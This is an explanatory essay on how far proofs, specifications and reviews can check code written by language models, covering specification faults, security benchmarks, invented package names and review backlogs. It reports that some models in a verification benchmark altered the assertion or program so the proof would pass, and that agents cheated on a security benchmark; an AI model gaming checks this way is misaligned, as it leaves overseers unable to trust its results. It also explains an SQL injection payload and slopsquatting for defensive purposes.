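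The physical world is probably the hardest limit on what can be proved. A verifier can prove that the cruise control from earlier always sets the throttle between 0 and 1. To prove that the car never goes more than 5 metres per second too fast, an engineer also needs a mathematical model of the engine, the brakes and the hill, and the proof then applies only to that model. If the speed sensor freezes or the road is steeper than the model allows, the proof no longer applies. Only measurements can show whether the model is close enough to the real car, as would be true in many of the fields that Ammann wants to reach.

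Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty will move from proofs to specifications. Qian and colleagues measured how far it already has. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote code that passed verification for an average of 94% of the problems when they supplied the specifications. When it also had to write the specifications, only about 60% of its solutions both passed verification and covered everything the problem asked for.

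## How do we know the specification says what was meant?

Dafny accepts this sorting method:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The postcondition requires the output to be in ascending order. The method returns an empty list for every input. An empty list has no elements that could be out of order, so the proof is valid, but the method is useless. Whoever wrote the specification forgot to require that the output contain the elements of the input.

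Adding that requirement takes some care. For the input 5, 2, 2, the table shows which outputs four versions of the specification permit:

| Output | Ascending order | Ascending order, same length | Ascending order, same length, no missing or new values | Ascending order, permutation of the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty list | Yes | No | No | No |
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2, 5, 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
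| 2, 2, 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A permutation contains the same elements the same number of times, in any order. In Dafny, the extra line is `ensures multiset(a) == multiset(b)`. With it, the specification permits exactly one output for each list of numbers.

### Too weak, too strong, or a copy of the code

A specification is too weak if it permits results nobody wanted, like the first three in the table. It is too strong if it forbids acceptable results. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) show both faults in *Beyond Type-checking* with a small requirement that a program, given a whole number x, return any larger whole number y. They tried several specifications on the inputs -1, 0 and 1. For each input they listed two right outputs, x + 1 and x + 2, and two wrong ones, x and x - 1.

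| Precondition | Postcondition | Right outputs permitted | Wrong outputs rejected | Required inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | y > x | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| none | y ≥ x | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| none | y = x + 1 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| x > 0 | y > x | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| false | y > x | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 3 |

The postcondition y ≥ x is too weak because a program could satisfy it by returning x itself. The postcondition y = x + 1 is too strong because it would reject a correct program that returns x + 2. In the last two rows the postcondition is right, but the precondition excludes inputs that the program has to handle. If the precondition is never true, the specification permits no inputs, so a proof succeeds for any program, and testing only the postcondition would not reveal the problem.

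A specification can also just repeat the code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, give an example from a programming contest. A rhombus of order 1 is a single cell, and each further order adds the cells that share a side with the previous shape. A rhombus of order n therefore has 2n(n - 1) + 1 cells, and the program returns that number. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote a specification requiring the result to equal 2n(n - 1) + 1. The verifier proved this immediately, but the proof shows only that the program computes its own formula. If the programmer had typed n + 1 instead of n - 1, a specification copied from the code would have contained the same mistake, and the proof would still have succeeded.

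When GPT-5.5 also saw the requirement, it wrote a specification that builds up the count one order at a time, as the problem does. This specification is a better check of whether the program is right, but the verifier couldn't prove it, because the proof needs a step that such tools don't find automatically. A developer who judged the two specifications by whether the proof succeeded would have kept the less useful one.

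### Why no proof can settle the question

No proof can show that a formal specification matches what people want. A proof connects one formal text with another, and what people want from a program is not a formal text. They may not even have decided what should happen in unusual cases. They could write their intention in logic and prove that the specification agrees with it, but they would then have to ask whether the new text says what they meant.

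Missile defence is an extreme case, and Parnas devoted another of his 1985 essays to why proofs could not make its software reliable. Nobody could know for certain before the battle what the enemy's warheads and decoys would be like, so a proof could only have shown that the program followed somebody's guesses about them.

Most specifications are easier to correct than one for software used in a missile war, because people can use the program and change what they dislike. Parnas described programmers who flew by helicopter to Navy ships to modify software. He thought military software became reliable only through such changes, but a missile war would be over before programmers could make them.

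### How well models write specifications

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, asked six models to write Rocq specifications for the 164 problems in HumanEval. One problem is to sort every third element of a list, starting with the first, and leave the others in place, so 9, 1, 2, 4 becomes 4, 1, 2, 9. A good specification requires that the output be a permutation of the input, that every third element be in ascending order, and that the others stay in place. Without the permutation requirement, the specification would also permit 0, 1, 2, 0 for that input.

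Yang and colleagues checked each specification by having a model try to prove that the specification permits the right output for many concrete inputs. They then looked for wrong outputs that it also permits. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the model that did the proving, wrote specifications that passed all the checks for 28% of the problems. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did so for about 15%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 for about 1%.

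These scores understate the quality of the specifications. Experts had written and reviewed a specification for each problem, and Gemini could complete the proofs about correct outputs for only 30% of these expert specifications. A proof can therefore fail because the specification is bad or because the prover isn't good enough. Syntax is a clearer measure, and the models differed widely on it. Rocq rejected 22% of Gemini's specifications as malformed and 92% of DeepSeek's. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

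A well-formed specification can still mean the wrong thing. Nair and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write specifications for 350 Lean tasks, using four combinations of prompts and tools. On the 189 tasks from Verina, between 85% and 96% of the attempts produced a specification that Lean accepted as well formed. A specification for sorting that said only "the output is in ascending order" would pass that check too. They also ran the Verina specifications on examples, but 357 of the 469 failures involved errors in the testing software, so the results do not show how many specifications were wrong.

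*LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave the models less freedom. Each of its 630 C programs already contained an assertion, a condition that has to hold at a certain point in the program. The models had to add the preconditions, invariants and other statements that Frama-C, a verifier for C, needed to prove the assertion. Some models changed the assertion instead, and other answers changed the program. One assertion required every element of an array to be 0, and a model rewrote it to allow some elements to be 1.

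When Xu and colleagues excluded such answers, success rates fell by about a fifth on average. On the 360 newest programs, models that reasoned before answering dropped from 12.4% to 10.2% on their first attempt, and models that did not reason dropped from 4.6% to 3.0%. All 15 models had publicly available weights, and leading commercial models may do better. A comparison with the original, like Rust-Prover's, catches this kind of cheating, but it can't be used when the model writes the assertion itself, because there is no original to compare against.

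### Specifications that inherit a fault

People often ask for a specification of existing code, and the code may be wrong. Wang and colleagues tested three models in this situation, using 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 contest problems. Of these, 500 were correct and 903 were faulty. The models received the requirement and the program, without being told whether the program was correct, and had to write a specification for checking the program against the requirement. A good specification makes verification fail when the program is faulty.

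With GPT-5.5, only 26.0% of the faulty programs got a well-formed specification that matched the requirement. The share was slightly lower with GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro. Most of the other well-formed specifications also failed verification, but for the wrong reasons, such as a mistake in the specification itself. A failed verification was weak evidence of a fault, because more than four-fifths of the correct programs also failed.

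A successful proof of a faulty program is more dangerous. Of the 1,730 well-formed specifications for faulty programs, 185 let the program pass. Of these, 74 were too weak to expose the fault, and the other 111 described what the faulty code did instead of what was required. GPT-5.5 wrote the fewest specifications that let a faulty program pass, but 27 of its 33 described the faulty code's behavior. The user then has a valid proof, and the verifier's output does not show that the specification has the same fault as the program.

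Repeated revision can make a specification less faithful to the requirement, because an agent can always get the proof to succeed by describing whatever the code does. Wang and colleagues therefore let a second model stop the revisions, even if verification had failed, when it judged that the specification matched the requirement. Revision raised the overall success rate for faulty programs from 25% to 29%. But GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with revision, and its rate of faithful specifications was highest after the first round.

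Models need the code to write loop invariants, which limits the obvious remedy of hiding it from them. When they saw only the requirement and the function's header, they produced a provable specification for 9% of the correct programs, compared with 23% when they saw only the code. The procedure also had the models work out the preconditions and postconditions from the requirement before they saw the code, but that step alone made almost no difference.

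The figure of one in four is probably too low for today's models at full strength. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning. They classified the specifications by running them on up to 40 test cases, a method that agreed only moderately with people's judgments, and they could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's 727 well-formed specifications. Another result, from a subset of 557 programs, is harder to explain away. GPT-5.5 followed each program step by step in ordinary language, then judged whether it met the requirement. It approved 88% of the correct programs and only 6% of the faulty ones. This method doesn't prove that a program is correct, but it found faults much better than asking the same model for a formal specification did.

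### Examples and altered programs

The simplest way to check a specification is to show the user concrete examples of what it permits. Someone who can't read logic can still say whether an order of exactly $50 should get free delivery. The examples should include wrong outputs as well as right ones, and inputs that the program must accept, or they will miss some of the faults in the table about y > x. One example is rarely enough. Of Gemini's 164 specifications in the Rocq study, 100 passed the first example but only 46 passed every example, though prover failures account for part of the drop.

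Another method tests the specification against mutants, which are correct programs altered to contain a small fault. The developer checks whether the specification rejects each one. Suppose one mutant of a sorting program sorts in descending order and another drops the last element. The specification "the output is in ascending order" rejects the first but accepts the second, which shows the developer what the specification is missing.

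Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, used this method to judge assertions that models had placed inside programs. For example, a program that merges overlapping time intervals should first sort them by starting point. A model might assert only that the number of intervals is at least zero, which is true in every program, right or wrong. Or it might assert that the intervals do not overlap before the program has merged them, which fails on correct programs. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an older open model, wrote assertions that usually ran but scored only 0.17 to 0.26 out of 1 for rejecting altered programs. When Le-Anh and colleagues trained models on assertions that had passed this check, the score rose by up to 358%.

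Yang and colleagues found no such benefit in the Rocq study. They tested specifications against ten wrong outputs per problem, produced by altered programs, but this eliminated none that had already passed the examples of right outputs. The problems were simple, and the models had to describe the whole result, so there may have been few weak specifications left to find. The check could also miss weak specifications, because it attempted a proof only if a model first classified the specification as permitting the wrong output. Altered programs are probably most useful where a specification covers only part of what a program does.

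### Writing the specification twice

Two people or models can also write specifications separately, and a prover can then try to show that each implies the other. If the specifications disagree, somebody has to decide which is right. Nair and colleagues give an example from the CLEVER benchmark, in which the task is to compute a triangle's area from its base and height. The reference specification has a misplaced bracket, so it requires nothing unless the base is 0. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, it permits an area of 999, while GPT-5.6 Sol's specification requires 3. An evaluator that treated the reference as correct would have marked the better specification as wrong.

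Proving that two specifications are equivalent is often hard. For the integer square root of N, GPT-5.6 Sol's specification and the benchmark's both required that r × r ≤ N and N < (r + 1) × (r + 1), and the prover confirmed that they were equivalent. For adding two numbers, the model's specification required the result to equal x + y, and the benchmark's required the result minus x minus y to equal 0. These mean the same, but the prover found no proof. Across all the Verina and CLEVER tasks, it succeeded for at most about 2% of the specifications produced with any one combination of prompts and tools. A failed search therefore leaves it unclear whether two specifications are equivalent, unless it also finds an input on which they differ.

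These experiments measured how hard equivalence is to prove, not how many mistakes a second author would catch. Two authors may also misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way, just as Knight and Leveson's students made some of the same mistakes in their programs.

### Explanations that people can check

Many users can't read a formal specification or the code. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) translates the code into restricted English for them. Fixed rules do most of the translation, because a language model writing the whole explanation freely could leave out the detail that was wrong. The model describes only the parts that would otherwise be hard to read, such as library calls.

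A model then compares the explanation with the prompt and flags possible mismatches for the user to review. For instance, the user may have asked for A and B to be combined without giving a formula, while the code computes (A + B)/2. The user then confirms or corrects the formula. The explanation also describes formal properties in words, for example that sorting a list must not change which elements it contains. Once the user approves a property, a tool searches for inputs on which the code violates it.

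Yuan and colleagues first studied about 400 faults in code from two models. A reader could have recognized more than four-fifths of them from the explanation, and nearly half of those came from gaps in the prompt. In the main experiment, the share of correct programs started between 28.7% and 73.2%, depending on the model and the set of tasks, and rose to between 65.4% and 93.5%. The method also did better than one that showed users example tests.

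However, the users in that experiment were simulated by a language model that could see a correct solution. Real users often have a less precise idea of what they want. In a smaller study, eight people worked on eight tasks that the model had failed at first, and the final success rate was between those of the two models with simulated users. That is encouraging, but with so few people and tasks the estimate is imprecise. The method also takes effort. With GPT-5.4, users faced about nine questions per general programming task and 86 per finance task, although more than half of the questions led to a change in the code.

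### Is a specification easier to review than code?

Supporters of formal verification often reply that people can review the specification instead of the code because it is shorter. This is true when a result is easy to describe but hard to compute. The two conditions for an integer square root fit on one line, and a reviewer can test them with an example. If N = 10, r must be 3, since 9 ≤ 10 < 16. The conditions are the same for every method of finding the root, so nobody has to review them again when an agent writes a faster method. The theorem that decompressing compressed data returns the original is also far shorter than the compression library it describes.

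Other programs have no such short description. Sorting every third element of a list `l` takes one line of Python:

`l[::3] = sorted(l[::3])`

The Rocq specification for the same task takes more than a dozen lines. The specification of an income tax program has to contain the tax rules, just as the program does. Parnas wrote in 1985 that the mathematical expressions describing a program were often "notably harder to understand than the program itself". Tools have improved since then, but the specification of a complicated program can still be complicated.

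The number of lines can also be misleading, because a reviewer has to understand every definition the specification uses. About 40% of the specifications the experts wrote for the Rocq study contained recursive functions, which are themselves small programs. When the experts avoided such functions, the specifications became longer and harder to read. The triangle specification takes only a few lines, yet its misplaced bracket is easy to overlook.

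Even a careful reviewer may miss what a specification leaves out. Every statement in the specification of `Sort` is true of a correctly sorted list, so someone who checks it line by line will find nothing to correct. The missing condition is easier to notice when a tool shows the reviewer that the specification permits an empty list as the result of sorting 5, 2, 2.

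## How secure is code written by language models?

Security requirements are easy to leave out of a specification. Someone who asks for a web page where customers can look up an order by its secret code seldom adds that the page must not reveal anyone else's order. A program can do everything in such a request and still have a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit.

Suppose a coding agent writes this Python code for the page, in which `code` is whatever the visitor typed:

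```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE code = '" + code + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

The program joins pieces of text into a query in SQL, the language that most databases use. If a customer types K7Q2, the query ends in `code = 'K7Q2'` and the database returns that order. An attacker types `' OR '1'='1` instead, and the query ends in

`code = '' OR '1'='1'`

Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every order, and the database returns them all. Programmers call this attack SQL injection. The safe form keeps the query and the value apart:

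`db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE code = ?", (code,))`

The database now takes the query's structure from the text with the question mark and treats whatever the visitor typed only as a value. It looks up the attacker's text as an order code and finds no match.

Both versions give the same result for every ordinary order code, so they pass the same functional tests. Passing even thousands of these tests would offer little protection, because an attacker can choose an input that the tests don't cover.

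### From Copilot to coding agents

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) was an early measurement of the security of code from GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types. The researchers wrote 89 unfinished programs, each with a gap where an obvious completion could introduce a particular kind of flaw, and asked Copilot for up to 25 suggestions per gap. They checked for that flaw with a scanning tool called CodeQL, and by hand in the cases CodeQL couldn't handle. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable, including 33 of the 57 from the three scenarios about SQL injection. The study did not check whether the programs worked, and the tool it tested is now five years old.

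Later benchmarks run each program through functional tests and then attack it. *BAXBENCH* (2025) has models write web backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. In one task, the model writes a calculator, and a functional test sends it `3 + 4 - 2` and checks that it returns 5. A model could pass this test by handing the text to Python's built-in evaluator, but the calculator would then run any Python expression an attacker sent. An attacker could tie up the server just by sending `10**10**10`, a number with ten billion zeros.

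Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, took 186 tasks from real Python projects. In each, a person had written a feature with a vulnerability that the project later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and had an agent write it again. One task was to rewrite a password-checking function from the web framework Django. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a version that returned immediately if an account had no usable password, whereas the secure version takes about the same time in every case. An attacker could find out which usernames exist by timing the replies.

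Two benchmarks have tested newer models. The *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* is a public ranking of agents by Endor Labs, a security company. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three tasks: filling in a function, writing a whole file, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. Its instructions never mention security, and hidden tests replay a known attack against the running program.

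| Benchmark | Tasks | Highest share that worked | Highest share that worked and resisted the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BAXBENCH*, 2025 | 392 web backends | 60% (o1) | 35% (o3-mini) |
| Zhao and colleagues, December 2025 | 186 features in Python projects | 57.0% (Claude 4 Sonnet) | 12.9% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Endor Labs, April 2026 | Tasks from real software | 84.9% (GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) | 24.0% (GPT-5.5) |
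| Wu and colleagues, October 2026 | 450 tasks in seven languages | 91.3% | 25.1% (Claude Fable 5) |

The tasks differ, so the rows do not form a trend. But many working programs in each benchmark were vulnerable, including about half in *BAXBENCH* and about four in five from the Claude 4 Sonnet agent that got 57% of its features working. The true share of secure programs could be lower, since a program that resists the benchmark's attacks may have other flaws.

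Endor Labs later found that scoring errors and cheating by agents had inflated some of its results, but the gap between working and secure code remained after it corrected the results. Endor Labs reports that Claude Fable 5.1 has since taken first place on both measures.

### Are people any better?

None of these studies gives a fair human baseline. Zhao and colleagues selected features that people had first written insecurely, so the original programmers would have scored zero. Wu and colleagues also started from known vulnerabilities, and for most of the languages they favoured ones whose fixes changed many lines and files. Low scores on such tasks show that agents repeat many of people's mistakes, but don't show that agents make more mistakes than people do. The rates are also a poor guide to the security of ordinary code, much of which never handles anything an attacker can influence.

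The most widely quoted figure comes from Veracode, a company that sells security testing. According to IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code*, Veracode found vulnerabilities in 45% of AI-generated code. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) also attributes a figure of about 45% to Veracode, but describes it as the share of solutions with severe flaws among those that pass all functional tests. These measure different things, so the number should not be cited as the share of all AI-written code that is insecure. *Beyond Pass@k* also attributes to Veracode the finding that AI-generated code introduces 2.74 times as many vulnerabilities as human-written code. This figure is also second-hand, and the ratio means little unless people and models did comparable tasks.

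### What agents leave out

The agents that Wu and colleagues tested did best when the defence was a local check that careful programmers write anyway. For memory-handling flaws, where the defence is often to check that an index lies inside an array, 34.3% of attempts produced code that both worked and was secure. The agents almost always failed when the defence depended on an unstated policy. Only 0.7% of attempts succeeded on tasks about what data a program may reveal. The figure was 2.4% for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact off-limits addresses, such as machines on a company's internal network.

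An agent can test its code thoroughly and still miss a security risk. In one task, Kimi K3 had to write a service that imports uploaded archives containing YAML, a text format for structured data. It used the YAML library's default loader, which creates any type of program object the file specifies and so could let an attacker run code on the server. Kimi K3 wrote 33 checks, and found and fixed a problem with damaged archives. Its service passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's restricted loader and passed both sets of tests.

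Agents also copy flaws from existing code in a project. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 pairs of tasks from C and C++ projects. In each task, the agent had to fill a gap in the code where a memory flaw had previously occurred. The two tasks in a pair differed only in how secure similar code elsewhere in the project was. For example, one version might include a bounds check that the other lacked. When the similar code was less secure, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average. The agents tested included recent ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

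The effect was much smaller, 3.4 points, when agents wrote a new web backend beside unrelated insecure ones. Secure neighbouring code made the new code more secure than no neighbouring code did. Repairing old code may therefore improve the code that agents write later. Telling agents to follow the existing style made them copy more flaws. Warning them about the existing code reduced the copying but did not stop it.

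A general reminder to write secure code takes almost no effort to add and helps some models. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to every task, asking for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure solutions rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and two other models gained about 16 percentage points each, while the share of working solutions hardly changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only one point. Most solutions were still insecure, and the reminder did little to prevent flaws that depend on unstated policies.

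Zhao and colleagues had already included a general reminder in their experiments. When they also told Claude 4 Sonnet exactly which type of weakness to avoid, the share of its solutions that were both working and secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%, and slightly fewer solutions worked. That model is much older than the ones Wu and colleagues tested, which may explain part of the difference.

### Packages that do not exist

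Attackers can also get into a program through the software it depends on. Most programs use packages, ready-made code that developers download from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. If an attacker has registered the invented name and a developer or agent installs the package, the attacker's code runs on their machine. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

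A model writes a package name token by token, and nothing checks the name against the registry unless the developer adds that step. Many invented names follow a pattern. The Python image library Pillow, for example, appears in code as `PIL`, so `pip install pil` looks right but refers to a different package. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, suggests that models learn such names from tutorials that use a package's informal name. Models also extend naming conventions too far. The JavaScript framework Ember includes the module `@ember/service` in its main package, so a model that tells the user to install it separately has invented a package.

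In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues checked 576,000 pieces of code from 16 models for packages that do not exist. Churilov reports that, on average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Churilov put the same programming questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and found rates between 3.6% and 5.0%. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, so the gap between open and commercial models had closed, at least among leading ones. But the best new model only matched the 3.6% rate of GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the older models.

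Invented packages are easy to miscount. Earlier versions of Churilov's study gave higher rates, partly because they counted correct references such as `PIL` as invented packages. The corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The study did not cover smaller models or agents that can look a name up before using it.

So far, people seem to have registered few of these names. Of 2,282 names that did not exist when the models suggested them, people registered 25 within about six months. At least one of those 25 packages contained malware, while others may belong to researchers or to people who wanted to keep the names from attackers. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had already removed for containing malware. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one could reach customers of several AI companies.

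Registries limit the damage, although neither PyPI nor npm reviews a newcomer's first upload. PyPI prohibits some names and treats certain variant spellings as the same name. Churilov sent PyPI's security team an early list of invented names, and 41 of them could still be registered under these rules. On npm, only the Ember organization can publish packages whose names start with `@ember/`.

A lock file also protects a project by recording the exact version of every package it uses, usually with a checksum of the contents, so that later installations either get the same files or fail. This stops an attacker from swapping a package after the project has adopted it, but it does not protect the first installation. If an agent adds an invented package name that an attacker has already registered, the lock file records the attacker's package, so somebody has to check each new entry.

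Checking that a package exists is not enough. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested models that run on a user's own computer and flagged suspicious package names in the code they wrote. Half of the flagged names, including `pil`, were already on PyPI as poor imitations of well-known projects. *PackMonitor* (2026) blocks invented names as the model writes, but this also stops helping once an attacker has registered the name.

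### Can models find and repair the flaws?

Agents that introduce a vulnerability can often recognize it afterwards. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked to explain the code, they attributed the flawed choice to similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. The agents therefore had much of the knowledge they needed but did not apply it while writing. A separate review by the same model should catch some flaws, if someone requests it. Working longer on the original task does not replace this review, because in tests by Wu and colleagues, attempts that produced working, secure code generally took about as many steps as those that produced working but vulnerable code.

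One model may notice flaws that another misses. Of Wu and colleagues' 450 tasks, the best model solved 113 securely, but 198 were solved securely by at least one of the six models tested. Wu and colleagues suggest having one model review another's code, though they did not test this. No model solved the remaining 252 tasks securely, so a model reviewing code for those tasks would probably miss some of the flaws too.

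Repairing a vulnerability is harder than recognizing one, because the new code must remove the flaw and still do its job. *SecProbe* (2026) tested agents on 353 tasks that involved finding and repairing vulnerabilities. The best combination of model and harness used GLM-5.3 and passed every check in 28.3% of runs. The best combination with GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 25.2%. Partial repairs, which may still leave an attacker a way in, were common.

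A reviewer's usefulness also depends on how often it raises false alarms. Sun and colleagues' figure of 69.9% comes only from vulnerable code, so a reviewer that called every program vulnerable would score 100%. The nearest measurement of false alarms comes from Wang and colleagues' study of contest programs, which looked at ordinary faults rather than security flaws. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 12% of the correct programs when it judged them in ordinary language. Suppose a security reviewer had that false-alarm rate and caught 70% of real flaws. If 50 of 1,000 changes to a project were vulnerable, it would catch 35 of them and raise 114 false alarms. More than three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong, and developers might soon stop reading them.

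One way to reduce false alarms is to require the model to demonstrate each flaw it reports. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) tests agents on 344 known flaws in the Linux kernel and in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox. An agent gets credit only for a demonstration that triggers the crash caused by the flaw, and a demonstration that needs administrator rights does not count if an ordinary user could have reached the flaw. A company applying this rule to its own code would see far fewer false alarms, but it would discard warnings about real flaws that the agent found but could not demonstrate.

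## Can people keep up with the code that machines write?

Checking a warning takes a developer's time, and developers have much more code to check than they did two years ago. In most companies, a programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague reads before anyone merges them. Programmers can write pull requests much faster with AI, but their colleagues read them no faster than before.

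### How much code AI writes

Google's chief executive wrote in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of all new code at the company and that engineers approve it (Pichai, 2026, *Cloud Next '26*). He did not say how Google calculates that share. It was 50% the previous autumn and 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

The counting method can greatly change the share of code credited to AI. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reports that the company divided the number of characters programmers accepted from AI suggestions by the total they accepted or typed by hand, leaving out pasted text. If a programmer accepts 400 characters, types 400 and pastes 1,000, AI gets credit for 50% of the code, although it supplied only 22% of the text. Google may count differently now that agents write whole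 changes on their own.

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged into Anthropic's production software, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company considers this figure cautious because it cannot trace every line Claude wrote, and because other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines. Its leaders have also spoken of 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* asked the company to publish such a number more formally and to explain exactly how it was measured.

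Nobody independent has checked Google's or Anthropic's figure, and both companies sell AI that writes code. In January, Fortune (2026) reported a much lower outside estimate from a study in the journal *Science*, which found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions it examined from the United States on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The figures need not conflict, because AI companies probably use these tools more than most developers do.

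A percentage also doesn't show the total amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines, not their value.

### One company's attempt to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to each merge twice as many pull requests within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

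Output did roughly double, though it took ten months. The 564 developers who were active for at least three months averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

AI does not account for all of that. To estimate its share, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 46% gain at the level of use reached in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI and rose further as they kept using it. Two other methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods underestimate an effect that grows with use, but they accept that its size is uncertain.

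The increase in pull requests doesn't seem to come from splitting work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The age of the code mattered more. AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect could have been due to chance. None of these figures measures how useful the additional code was.

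### What happens to the review queue

A hypothetical team produces 100 changes a week and has time to review 110. If AI doubles the team's output to 200 and review capacity stays the same, the backlog grows by 90 changes a week. After ten weeks, 900 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait more than eight weeks for its turn.

The team could clear the queue by letting 90 changes a week through unread. Suppose 5% of changes contain a serious fault and a careful review catches 60% of those faults. Before AI, two faults a week got past the reviewers. Now 2.2 get through in the reviewed changes and 4.5 in the unread ones, or 6.7 in total. Output has doubled, but the number of faults that get through has more than tripled, even though the example assumes AI makes no more mistakes per change than people do. The team could instead review every change by spending about half as long on each, but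 its reviewers would probably catch fewer faults.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. People did more reviews than before, but they reviewed, and commented on, a smaller share of the pull requests. The company relied much more on AI reviewers to make up the difference.

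| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, as before, and approved about twice as many without a word.

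Pull requests that undo an earlier change, called reverts, made up a slightly smaller share of the total than before. That share should have risen if thinner reviews had let through many more faults. After an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same project.

This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it would miss some kinds of damage. Developers revert a faulty change only if somebody notices the fault, and they often fix it with a new change instead. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, a larger increase than for pull requests in general. He and colleagues could not tell whether the added fixes dealt with old bugs or with new ones in AI-written code. Their data did not cover outages or how hard the code will be to maintain.

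Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than comparable ones by the same author. In open-source projects, however, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, possibly because agents get smaller and better-defined tasks there. Pull requests can also merge quickly because nobody reviews them. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

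Automated reviewers can take over part of the work. Anthropic has Claude read every proposed change to its code. In a test on past changes, Anthropic found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs that its engineers had missed and that had caused incidents on the claude.ai website. Anthropic still describes human review as a bottleneck.

### More code than releases

So far, most of the additional code has not led to a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people had access to such tools. Developers who used everything from autocomplete to autonomous agents made 180% more commits, which are saved batches of changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only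 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users can install.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by treating software production as a chain, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How much AI helps then depends on how easily more code can make up for a shortage of human effort. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, extra code is useless without extra effort, and the higher the number, the more easily one can replace the other. The estimate here is 0.25, which is low. If code and effort count equally, one stage of the chain follows the formula

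`output = (0.5 * code^-3 + 0.5 * effort^-3)^(-1/3)`

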